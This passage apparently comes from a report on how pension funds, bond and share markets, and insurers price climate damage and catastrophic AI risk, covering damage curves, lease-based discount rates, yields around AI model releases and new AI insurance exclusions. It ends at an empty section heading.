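The difference between GDP losses in 2100 and losses of share value today cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 2% and 50–60%.

Trust and colleagues suggest a simple way round the arguments over damage curves. A fund assumes that the economy is destroyed at some temperature and works backwards. If total loss comes at 6°C and loss still rises with the square of warming, the loss at 3°C is 25% instead of 2%. The result depends less on the square than on the point used to fix the curve. Economists usually fix it at low temperatures, where they have some evidence, and extend it to high ones, where they have none. Working back from total loss also relies on a guess,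 but one that everyone can see.

A second report from the same partnership, *Climate Scorpion*, concentrated on the most severe possible outcomes (Government Actuary's Department, *Climate scientists and actuaries show the sting in climate's tail*). *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026), produced by the University of Exeter with Carbon Tracker, draws on the judgement of climate scientists. It argues that economic models increasingly understate the danger as the world approaches 2°C of warming, giving investors a false sense of security.

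### A fund that changed its scenarios

The Universities Superannuation Scheme pays the pensions of British university staff. Its *Improving climate analysis with the University of Exeter* (2023) introduces four scenarios that describe politics, markets and extreme weather instead of temperature paths. They range from rapid decarbonisation, supported by governments, markets and technology, to a pessimistic case. More than 40 experts helped set the assumptions, according to the Grantham Research Institute, a climate centre at the London School of Economics.

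These stories are probably more useful to an investment committee than a GDP figure for 2100. A committee can ask which shares would fall if a government abandoned its climate policy after a heatwave or a trade war, and act on the answer. But the scenarios end in 2030, when a member who joined the scheme at 25 in 2023 will be 32. USS made them more realistic by shortening its horizon to less than seven years, roughly the period Carney complained about.

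This may be the right trade-off for choosing investments, since nobody can pick shares for 2080. But it doesn't settle how much money and voting power the scheme should use now to avoid a world in which its younger members' pensions buy very little.

### The modellers' reply

The central banks published a list of what their estimate leaves out. *How does climate risk affect equity valuations*, from the French business school EDHEC, acknowledges that the popular tools need to change. It notes that some prominent long-term investors were criticised for reporting small losses at temperatures that would threaten whole societies.

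They do not accept that the true figure must be huge. Another EDHEC study, from its Climate Institute, traces the damage state by state for 500 large American firms and finds a loss of about 4% under current policies. The result holds across several climate-economy models, but depends on the scenario and the horizon. Norges Bank Investment Management says its own method could overstate the loss, because dividends may not fall as fast as GDP. Large shocks would also tend to lower interest rates, which supports share prices, though they would probably raise the risk premium too. People will adapt by moving, building defences and changing crops.

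The retraction also helps the modellers' case. For more than a year the most alarming official estimate rested on faulty data, and critics who wanted higher numbers had little reason to check it. The figures of 50% and more depend on judgements about tipping points that past data cannot test.

The commercial models' 2% still looks indefensible, since the fund that paid for it rejected it. A loss of around 10% is a reasonable estimate of the effects that the models include, but the critics are right that it gives little information about the tail. Suppose a fund thinks there is a 95% chance of losing 9% and a 5% chance of losing 55%. Its average loss is 11%, close to the modellers' estimate, but a 55% loss would ruin its members. Funds that publish only a central estimate leave out the tail much as value at risk does, but without stating a cut-off.

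### What changed in portfolios

If a pension fund believed the modellers, it would have little reason to act. A fund with 60% of its assets in shares loses about 5% if shares fall 9%, which is less than it might lose in an ordinary bad year. If it believed that shares could fall 55%, it would risk losing a third of its assets and would have to consider raising contributions now. In comments published with the actuaries' report, the investment adviser Julius Pursaill said that few trustee boards had made significant changes to their investments because of scenario analysis. He called it "an expensive exercise of little practical value" and feared that mild results were delaying action.

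Norway's fund is a harder case, because its managers thought the mild results were wrong. They still write that their climate estimates will "not in themselves be appropriate as a basis for management decisions". Even so, the fund more than tripled its stake in renewable energy infrastructure during 2025, to 0.4% of the fund, though the mandate allows 2%. It also pressed high-emitting companies to set net-zero targets, and the share of its portfolio's emissions covered by such targets rose from 57% in 2022 to 76% in July 2025. The managers found that companies they had pressed were more likely to set targets, but say they cannot easily separate their influence from that of regulators and other investors.

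Voting costs an owner almost nothing, but the fund did less with its climate votes in 2025 than in 2024. It supported a third of 114 shareholder climate proposals in 2024 and 21% of climate and environment proposals in 2025. In 2024 it opposed the re-election of 96 directors for mismanaging climate risk. In 2025 it voted against directors at 28 companies on climate and environmental grounds. It also discussed climate with 428 companies, down from 479. The managers say geopolitics pushed climate down companies' agendas. Some of the change in voting may reflect weaker proposals, since the fund rejects any it considers too prescriptive or unnecessary.

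In 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management sold or declined to buy shares in five companies because of climate risk, and reversed three earlier decisions. Since 2012 such sales have slightly raised the fund's returns, so they show good risk management more than a willingness to give up returns for a safer climate. In November 2025 the Ministry of Finance suspended new ethical exclusions, which had included some coal companies, pending a review of the rules. Pension Policy International's *Norway's oil fund shows gap between climate risk insight and action* reports Carbon Tracker's conclusion that the fund has one of the best frameworks for measuring climate risk but has not used it to move money out of fossil fuels. Carbon Tracker blames the fund's mandate, political expectations and uncertain global climate policy. Having to stay close to an index leaves the fund little room to sell, but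 it can still vote against company management.

### Pledges and a lawsuit

Many other investors had promised to bring the emissions of their portfolios to net zero by 2050, but in 2025 some dropped the promise or left the alliances built around it. In January, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspended its work within days. The equivalent alliance of banks closed in October. In May, CPP Investments, which invests the pension savings of more than 20 million Canadians, dropped its own 2050 commitment, citing legal changes in Canada that affected how others might interpret such a pledge.

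Fear of litigation is a plausible reason for dropping the pledges, as American politicians had attacked the alliances and Canada had tightened its law on environmental claims. A fund could also drop its pledge without changing its investments. But a 2050 pledge that an institution abandons within a few years, when keeping it becomes awkward, was never strong evidence that the institution cared about what happens in 2050.

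Some pension funds went to more trouble and expense to act on their views. The People's Pension, a large British scheme, moved about £28 billion away from State Street in early 2025, and the Dutch healthcare workers' fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock later that year. Both wanted managers whose stewardship fitted their own policies. Moving sums of that size takes time and money and hurts the managers who lose the business, so it is stronger evidence of a fund's views than a net-zero logo.

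CPP Investments' retreat also led four young contributors to sue it in the Ontario Superior Court in October 2025, alleging that it had mismanaged climate risk, partly by continuing to invest in fossil fuels, and had exposed their generation's pensions to undue risk. The law requires the fund to seek the highest return "without undue risk of loss". A fund whose model shows a 4% loss can argue that the risk is well within the normal range. The contributors' case is stronger if a court accepts that an improbable but ruinous loss decades away can count as undue. Such a suit can change a fund's policy even without a judgment. REST, a large Australian retirement fund, settled with a young member in 2020 by acknowledging that climate change was a material financial risk and adopting a net-zero goal.

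### How investors rank the danger

Krueger, Sautner and Starks, in *The Importance of Climate Risks for Institutional Investors* (2020), surveyed investors and found that they believed climate risks mattered financially and that some, especially the risk of new regulation, had already begun to materialise. The investors still ranked climate behind ordinary financial risk, which suggests that ignorance is not the main reason for its lower priority. Many, particularly the larger and longer-term investors, preferred talking to companies to selling their holdings.

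In a 2021 survey by the economists Stroebel and Wurgler, 861 finance academics, professionals and officials ranked regulation as the top climate risk to businesses and investors over the next five years, and physical damage as the top risk over the next 30. This is close to the tragedy of the horizon, since people in finance expect physical damage to become the larger problem after most of them have been judged on their results. The answers also help explain the portfolios, because a manager who expects regulation soon will press companies for transition plans and leave physical damage to later.

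### Dangers with no measured trend

Climate change is easier to model than most catastrophes. Funds have a temperature record, a physical theory and decades of figures on storm damage, yet their estimated losses for similar warming still range from 2% to more than half of their assets. For an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI, nobody can use past episodes to estimate the effect on growth. A fund that counts only what its models can quantify will record these risks as zero, which is more misleading than 2% because it gives critics no assumption to challenge.

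Investors can also measure companies' contributions to climate change in tonnes of greenhouse gases. Norway's fund can attribute 51 million tonnes to its holdings, rank the companies responsible and ask each one for an emissions target. No comparable figure exists for AI. The computing power used to train a model is measurable, but two models trained with the same amount could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. An owner that wanted to press AI developers would have to ask about safety testing, security and the conditions under which they would stop, and then judge the answers.

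The methods that carry over best are those that don't depend on the trend. A fund can write a story about a catastrophe, as USS did, without knowing its probability. It can also suppose, as Trust and colleagues propose, that it has permanently lost half its assets, then ask what could have caused the loss and what it might have done beforehand as an owner. Any fund could do this for AI with its existing staff.

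The difference in speed between climate change and sudden catastrophes matters more than the difference in data. A fund that underestimates warming can still sell some coastal property and vote differently ten years later, although the delay will have made the problem worse. After a sudden catastrophe, it may be too late to correct the mistake. Acting early is therefore more valuable for sudden dangers, yet funds face less pressure to do it, because sudden dangers have no equivalent of annual temperature records to make a board's inaction embarrassing.

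## Do market prices reflect the far future and the risk of catastrophe?

A fund can choose the damage curve it uses to model climate losses, but it has much less influence over market prices, which many buyers and sellers set. Most of them don't have to satisfy an actuary or a pensions regulator. When they trade assets that last for generations, they put a value on the distant future. If they also feared a catastrophe, bond yields or share prices might partly reflect that fear.

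### Homes on 100-year leases

Hardly any asset pays its owner nothing for a century and then starts paying. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, used home sales in Britain and Singapore to work out what such an asset would cost. Buyers in both places can own a home outright, as a freehold, or buy a leasehold, which gives much the same rights for a fixed term, usually between 99 and 999 years. Leaseholders pay nearly the whole price at the start, and when the term ends the home goes back to the freeholder. If a freehold flat costs more than an identical flat with 100 years left on its lease, the difference is what buyers will pay today for the rent from year 101 onwards.

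Giglio and colleagues compared the prices of leasehold and freehold homes using records of all home sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013, adjusting for location, size and other features. Homes with a 100-year lease sold for 10–15% less than freeholds. The discount was 5–8% for leases of 125 to 150 years, and it disappeared for leases of more than 700 years.

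If rents grow by g a year and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes after year T is

e^(−(r − g)T)

A 12% gap at 100 years implies that the discount rate exceeds rent growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. Rents grew by about 0.5% a year after inflation, so the discount rate is about 2.6% after inflation.

That is a low rate for housing, which Giglio and colleagues estimate returns 7–9% a year after inflation. They calculate that even a cautious 6.5% return, with optimistic rent growth of 2%, would produce a gap of only about 1%. Buyers of a flat worth £500,000 as a freehold would then pay about £5,500 for everything after year 100, but they actually pay about £60,000. Most likely, buyers apply high rates to the next few decades and much lower ones to the distant future. American public pension funds, by contrast, apply a single rate near 7%, before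 inflation, to almost every year.

The most serious doubt concerns lease renewal. During those years English law let leaseholders ask for an extension for a payment, and a tribunal set the price if the two sides disagreed. Buyers who expect to extend cheaply will pay nearly as much for a 100-year lease as for a freehold, which makes the far future look less valuable than it is. Buyers who expect an expensive dispute will pay less for the lease, which has the opposite effect. Giglio and colleagues think the two effects roughly cancel out. They find similar gaps in Singapore, where the government is by far the largest freeholder and approved only about 60% of applications to extend between 2007 and 2010.

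They also checked whether leaseholds sell for less because the homes are worse. Tenants pay the same rent for similar homes whatever the length of the lease, and the buyers of leaseholds and freeholds are similar. Short leases can be hard to mortgage, but the price gap persists for leases of 200 years, when any such difficulty is more than a century away.

Home buyers may not be a good guide to how institutions value the far future. A family that plans to move in ten years can pay more for a longer lease without caring about 2126, as long as it believes the next buyer will do the same. It also has no duty to anybody alive in the next century. The prices, the last of which date from 2013, don't show that buyers thought the world was safe, either. A yearly hazard adds roughly its own size to the discount rate, so a rate of 2.6% could include a 1% chance every year that everything ends. The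 lease study disproves little beyond the claim that people always treat the far future as worthless.

### Interest rates and two AI futures

People save in order to have more later. They have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, and less reason again if they expect to be dead. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Their rule, with the risk of extinction written separately, is

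r = ρ + h + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2% if growth is 1% and 31% if growth is 30%. With growth of 1% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, the real rate is about 12%.

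Long-term rates would rise even if the boom were still distant. If investors were certain that 30% growth would start in 20 years, the average rate over the next 30 years would be nearly 12%.

Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which measure the real rate directly because the bonds' payments adjust for inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasters' surveys from 89 countries also show that real rates tend to be higher where expected growth is higher. But the American series starts in 1999 and the British 20-year series in 1986, so neither contains two full, separate 20-year periods. The data also cover growth of only a few per cent a year, far below 30%. The extinction half rests on theory and on studies of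 how people save when they expect to die sooner, because no market has ever priced in human extinction.

### Yields in late 2026

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or that markets were badly underestimating it.

The yield has since almost doubled. In an interview on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this was still within historical norms and far lower than it would be if investors expected explosive growth soon. By August it was above 3%, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese report on the bond market. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the 10-year real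 yield on 2 December. The nominal 30-year yield peaked at 5.664% on 5 October and had fallen to 5.295% by 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

Expected inflation had stayed near 2.4%, so the rise up to August came almost entirely from the real part of the yield. AI is one of several causes:

- Borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that AI companies and governments were both selling many more bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion by mid-August, against $108 billion in the whole of 2025, and the American budget deficit was heading for about 6% of GDP.
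- Growth. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They give more weight to inflation and government deficits. JPMorgan Private Bank also suspects that investors expect an AI productivity boom, as Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports.

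A yield of about 3% doesn't rule out a substantial risk of human extinction. A 30-year bond is worthless to its owner if humanity dies out before it matures, so a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years should lower its price by 10%. That adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly yield, which would raise a real rate of 2% to about 2.4%.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
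|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

A chance of enormous riches has nearly the same effect on yields as a chance of extinction, because an extra dollar is worth very little to someone who is already very rich. Halperin's conclusion holds for investors who are nearly sure of either outcome, but a 3% yield is equally compatible with a one-in-four chance and with no chance at all. The whole rise in yields since 2022 would imply that investors now see a 34% risk of extinction by the 2050s if fear of extinction caused it, or that they expect incomes to grow 1.4 percentage points a year faster if expected growth did. The supply of bonds could also explain much of the rise.

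Institutions' own rules move long yields too. The Dutch change of discount curve in 2012 did so without altering anybody's view of the 2040s.

### Why the theory may fail

Chow and colleagues list several cases in which a boom would not raise rates. If AI could make people much richer or much poorer, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. People who care only about their income relative to their neighbours' gain nothing when everyone gets richer together, so they have no reason to save less. New products might also keep extra money useful, since a person who expects to be able to buy 30 more years of healthy life has good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on rates is unclear.

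Interest rates might instead rise because people compete for wealth, rather than because they want to smooth their spending. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, the households that are richest when advanced AI arrives end up controlling most of its labour, so people race to build up wealth beforehand and rates rise well before the technology exists.

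Relative status and new products affect only the growth half of the theory. Fear of extinction would still raise rates, so the extinction half is stronger. But people who fear extinction may not act as the theory predicts. Someone who thinks humanity has a 30% chance of dying out still sees a 70% chance of needing a pension, and borrowing heavily to spend now would ruin them financially if humanity survives.

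### What happens to yields when a new model appears

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US government bond yields moved from 30 trading days before major AI model releases to 30 days after, and compared the result with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. The current version, revised in July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

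Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi found that random dates would produce movements this large about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but 13% of the time in the 30-day window, so the result is only suggestive. It is stronger for the 17 releases around which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. Yields hardly moved around the other 13. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only 2023 and 2024, yields also fell.

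If faster AI progress raises expected growth or the fear of extinction, yields should have risen. In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure would add up to almost three percentage points. Unless other news raised the chance between releases, investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly chance of at least about 3%, which is hard to believe of the bond market Chow and colleagues described.

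Other explanations fit better. Good news about AI may enrich people who own shares, and the rich save more, so they buy more bonds. The news may also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In a later paper that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Maresca argues that AI could shift wealth towards shareholders, so that the cautious households who buy bonds expect to consume less. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

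*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) confirms that yields fall around the release of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. But it finds that yields rise around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The combined effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Investors do seem to notice new models, but the direction in which yields move is almost no evidence of whether investors fear a catastrophe.

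### AI shares as insurance against AI

Share prices are an even worse guide, because the prospect of extinction lowers them while the prospect of growth can raise or lower them. Profits would grow faster, but investors would also discount them at a higher rate. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the model releases.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) offers a reason why AI shares might be expensive even when investors dread AI. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the model, an AI "singularity" has a small chance of happening each year. It raises total output by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 75% of what it had before (0.5 × 1.5). The gains go to founders and early investors,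 whose stakes ordinary people cannot buy.

Investors can buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends more than triple in a singularity while those of other companies grow by a fifth. The household in the model is cautious enough to value an extra dollar about three times as much after losing a quarter of its income. Because AI shares pay out more when the household most needs the money, it will pay a high price for them, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected loss. The shares are only partial insurance because they do not replace lost wages.

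A greater risk of extinction reduces this premium. The shares pay nobody if a singularity kills everyone, so the likelier that is, the less useful they are as a hedge. The table gives share prices as multiples of a year's dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
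| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The second and fourth rows are nearly the same, so an observer who saw AI shares at 1.7 times the valuation of other shares could not tell whether investors expected no extinction or a 0.2% chance of it every year. Ordinary optimism about profits could also produce that ratio, and Chen accepts that the match between the model and actual share indices is loose. Chen also says that one result, on when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the table does not depend on it.

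Hedging matters when interpreting institutions' behaviour. A pension fund whose members may lose their jobs to AI has a prudent reason to own AI companies. Norway's stress test covers how such shares would fare if AI disappointed, but they would be most valuable to Chen's household if AI succeeded and left the household worse off.

### Testing for AI risk in the news

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. The sample is 7,787 articles on the subject, out of 387,051 that the *Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025. A statistical model sorted the articles into topics, and Shen matched 14 of these to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Four kinds appeared often enough to produce a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious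 use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how each company's shares responded to surprises in each measure, and compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

Only misinformation made a reliable difference to share returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49–0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6–7% a year, after adjusting for the usual risk factors. The result held in all 30 versions of the main regression. Despite its label, the misinformation measure jumped mainly when the newspaper covered the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and similar policy news, so Shen reads it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Investors seem to have demanded higher returns for bearing uncertainty about regulation, which finance professionals also ranked first among near-term climate risks.

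The category covering failures of AI systems, including severe ones, never produced a measure. This probably reflects what business journalists wrote more than what investors feared. Shen had also predicted that such failures would stay confined to particular systems and users for the time being, and so would not affect returns across the market.

### The bet that nobody can collect

Shen's method could not have found a price for the risk of extinction from AI, even with a decade of articles about it. A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its buyer, however likely extinction is. Extinction would also wipe out every other financial claim equally. Suppose a safe bond due in 30 years costs $40 and a claim on a company's dividend in that year costs $60. If investors come to believe there is a 50% chance of extinction before then, the prices fall to $20 and $30,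 and the dividend claim still costs one and a half times as much as the bond.

Shen compares shares with other shares, so any danger that would destroy them all cancels out. Andrews and Farboodi use the same cancellation with bonds. They compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds due at the same date, and found that the ratio changed around the time of model releases. A change in the perceived chance of extinction cannot explain that movement, so something else must account for at least part of the fall in yields.

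The general level of interest rates is the only remaining place where fear of extinction could show up, but it reflects growth, government borrowing and everything else that moves yields as well. Investors who think the level is wrong also have little reason to correct it. An investor who expects extinction could bet that bond prices will fall, but would profit only if other investors came to share that view while there was still time to spend the money.

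The remaining option is to spend more now. A private person can do that within limits, but institutions mostly cannot, because spending rules like Yale's and Norway's apply whatever the trustees or ministers believe about AI. Institutions with the longest obligations are therefore among the least able to act on fears about AI in ways that would affect market prices.

If other investors did push yields up for this reason, pension funds that discount at market rates would report smaller liabilities. A Dutch fund that owes €1 million in 30 years would report a liability of about €200,000 instead of €400,000 once investors believed in a 50% chance of extinction by then. The lower figure correctly reflects a lower expected payout, since in half the cases nobody would be left to collect a pension. But a trustee who looked only at the accounts could easily take the drop for good news.

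### Disasters that markets would survive

Prices can carry much more information about a war, a pandemic or an AI-enabled attack that leaves most people alive, because survivors could still collect on their investments. These risks also have the opposite effect on interest rates. Savings are worth more to people made poor by a disaster, so investors who fear one buy safe bonds and yields fall, according to the reasoning Freeman and Groom applied to pandemic preparedness.

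Suppose investors see a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts everyone's consumption by 40%. If their relative risk aversion is 2, a common assumption, a dollar is worth 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8 times, as much to them after the disaster, so the risk lowers the real interest rate by about 1.8 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by one point. An investor who feared extinction at 1% a year and the 40% disaster at 0.56% a year would accept the same interest rate as one who feared neither.

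For survivable disasters, then, comparing assets is more useful than looking at the level of rates. Fear of a pandemic should affect shares in an airline and a vaccine maker differently, and the difference would not cancel out. Shen's result for malicious use of AI is therefore more informative than the missing measure for system failures. Investors demanded no reliable premium for malicious use, which includes autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation, disasters that companies would mostly survive. But the category also includes petty fraud, and the newspaper's coverage may have been mostly about that.

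## Insurers and AI: exclusions, new cover and the uninsurable tail

Share prices and bond yields give only faint hints of what investors fear from AI. Insurance contracts are more explicit, because insurers must state in writing which losses they cover. Since 2025, many American insurers have obtained the right to exclude harm involving AI. A few specialists have begun to sell cover designed for such harm, though they seldom offer one customer more than $50 million.

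### Cover that nobody meant to sell

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies without thinking about AI. A general liability policy pays when a firm injures people or damages their property, usually whether a person or a program made the mistake. If a builder uses an AI tool to work out how much weight a balcony can bear and the balcony collapses, the insurer probably has to pay, although it never asked about AI or charged for it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was silent.

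An insurer in this position doesn't know how much AI risk it holds, and its customers don't know whether it will pay. The industry had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, and the two sides settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. During the dispute, Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

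Insurers have reason to move faster this time. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance. No one can say what a typical claim costs, either. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

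### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that American insurers can adopt. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's account of what each one removes from coverage.

| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer stops covering | Example |
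|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel | Both of the examples below |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and finished work | The builder's balcony collapses after the job is done |

The builder's insurer would still pay for the balcony if it added CG 40 48 to the general liability policy, but not if it added CG 40 47.

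Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an accusation may be enough to exclude a claim. Directors sued by a shareholder over a bad merger could lose their cover if the suit mentioned in passing that they had consulted a chatbot.

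More than 60 insurance groups had filed for AI exclusions by the summer of 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, CSIS reports. The filers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. But a filing only gives an insurer the right to use the wording, and AIG says it has no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

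The first counts found few AI exclusions in use. In August 2026, Rosanes reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A month later, Rosanes reported that the standard exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies (*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). That is a tiny share in a country with millions of businesses. But most business policies run for a year, so an insurer that decided in late 2026 to use the exclusion will apply it to most of its customers during 2027.

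Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading from general liability into professional cover. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what these exclusions mean. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

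The common conclusion that insurers have already abandoned most AI risk is overstated. The Geneva Association, the industry's own think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS treats this as evidence of a retreat, but insurers never offered many of those combinations. Insurance against claims by employees, for example, has never covered broken machines.

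### One model, 10,000 claims

Insurers worry more about many lawsuits arriving at once than about individual lawsuits. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Ten thousand AI claims can be routine for an insurer or can ruin it, depending on whether they share a cause. Suppose an insurer covers a million firms, and each independently has a 1% chance a year of making a mistake with AI that leads to a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects 10,000 claims a year, costing $1 billion, and even in a 1-in-200 bad year it would pay only about 3% more. Charging each firm $1,000 would cover the expected claims, before running costs.

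An insurer might cover 10,000 firms that use the same AI model, charging each $1,000 a year for $100,000 of cover. If a fault in the model affects all of them in one year, the insurer collects $10 million and owes $1 billion. A million firms that each had a 1% chance of making their own mistake would also claim about $1 billion a year, but they would pay $1 billion in premiums. Insurers usually reduce their risk by selling more policies, but this does not help when every customer uses the same model. With a million such customers, the insurer would collect $1 billion a year and owe $100 billion in the year of the fault.

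Spreading customers across providers helps a little. If 8,000 of the insurer's 10,000 customers were split evenly among the three big providers, and faults at each were independent, one fault would cost about $267 million. But the yearly chance of a fault at one or more of them would rise from 1% to about 3%, and there is no fourth provider of similar size to spread the risk further. Two providers would have faults in the same year only about once in 3,000 years, which is too rare to count under the European 1-in-200-year standard.

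Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because some problems could affect many providers at once. Examples include a trick that gets past every model's safeguards, a flaw in the software that connects agents to other systems, and a court ruling that widens everybody's liability. Trout and colleagues are partly reassured because providers run several models with different weaknesses, most firms that build on them keep a backup from a rival, and developers fix flaws quickly. No problem of this kind has yet caused a major loss. But a backup is most useful when a model stops working. If a model gives subtly wrong advice for a month before anybody notices, switching to a backup can't prevent claims for the harm already done.

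Insurers currently deal with the problem by setting low limits and excluding failures that start with the model provider. AXA XL's AI cover, for instance, protects firms that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the underlying model, at least for now, but admit that the distinction is hard to apply. When a hospital's AI tool invents a drug dose, the insurer would owe nothing if the model was at fault but might have to pay if the hospital had set the tool up badly. Neither side could prove the cause without detailed logs.

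### What is on sale

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, paying when a system falls below an accuracy agreed in advance. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's insurers, covers errors, poor performance and regulatory breaches up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers AI agents for up to $50 million. It insures only customers that pass its own safety standard, which includes quarterly tests by outsiders. Its policies come closest to insurance that makes AI safer, because a customer that fails the tests loses its cover.

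As of August, Rosanes had found no replacement for the excluded cover among "admitted" products, whose wording and prices state regulators oversee. Buyers have to use the specialist market, where state guarantee funds generally do not pay if the insurer fails.

AI developers can buy more cover than their customers can, but not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it passes no risk to anyone else unless it buys reinsurance.

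Insurers seem to be guessing when they price AI catastrophe cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a developer to pay 6–10% of the sum insured each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. An insurer that charged 10% could pay out the full sum insured once every ten years and break even before costs. Trout thinks nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

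### How far private money could stretch

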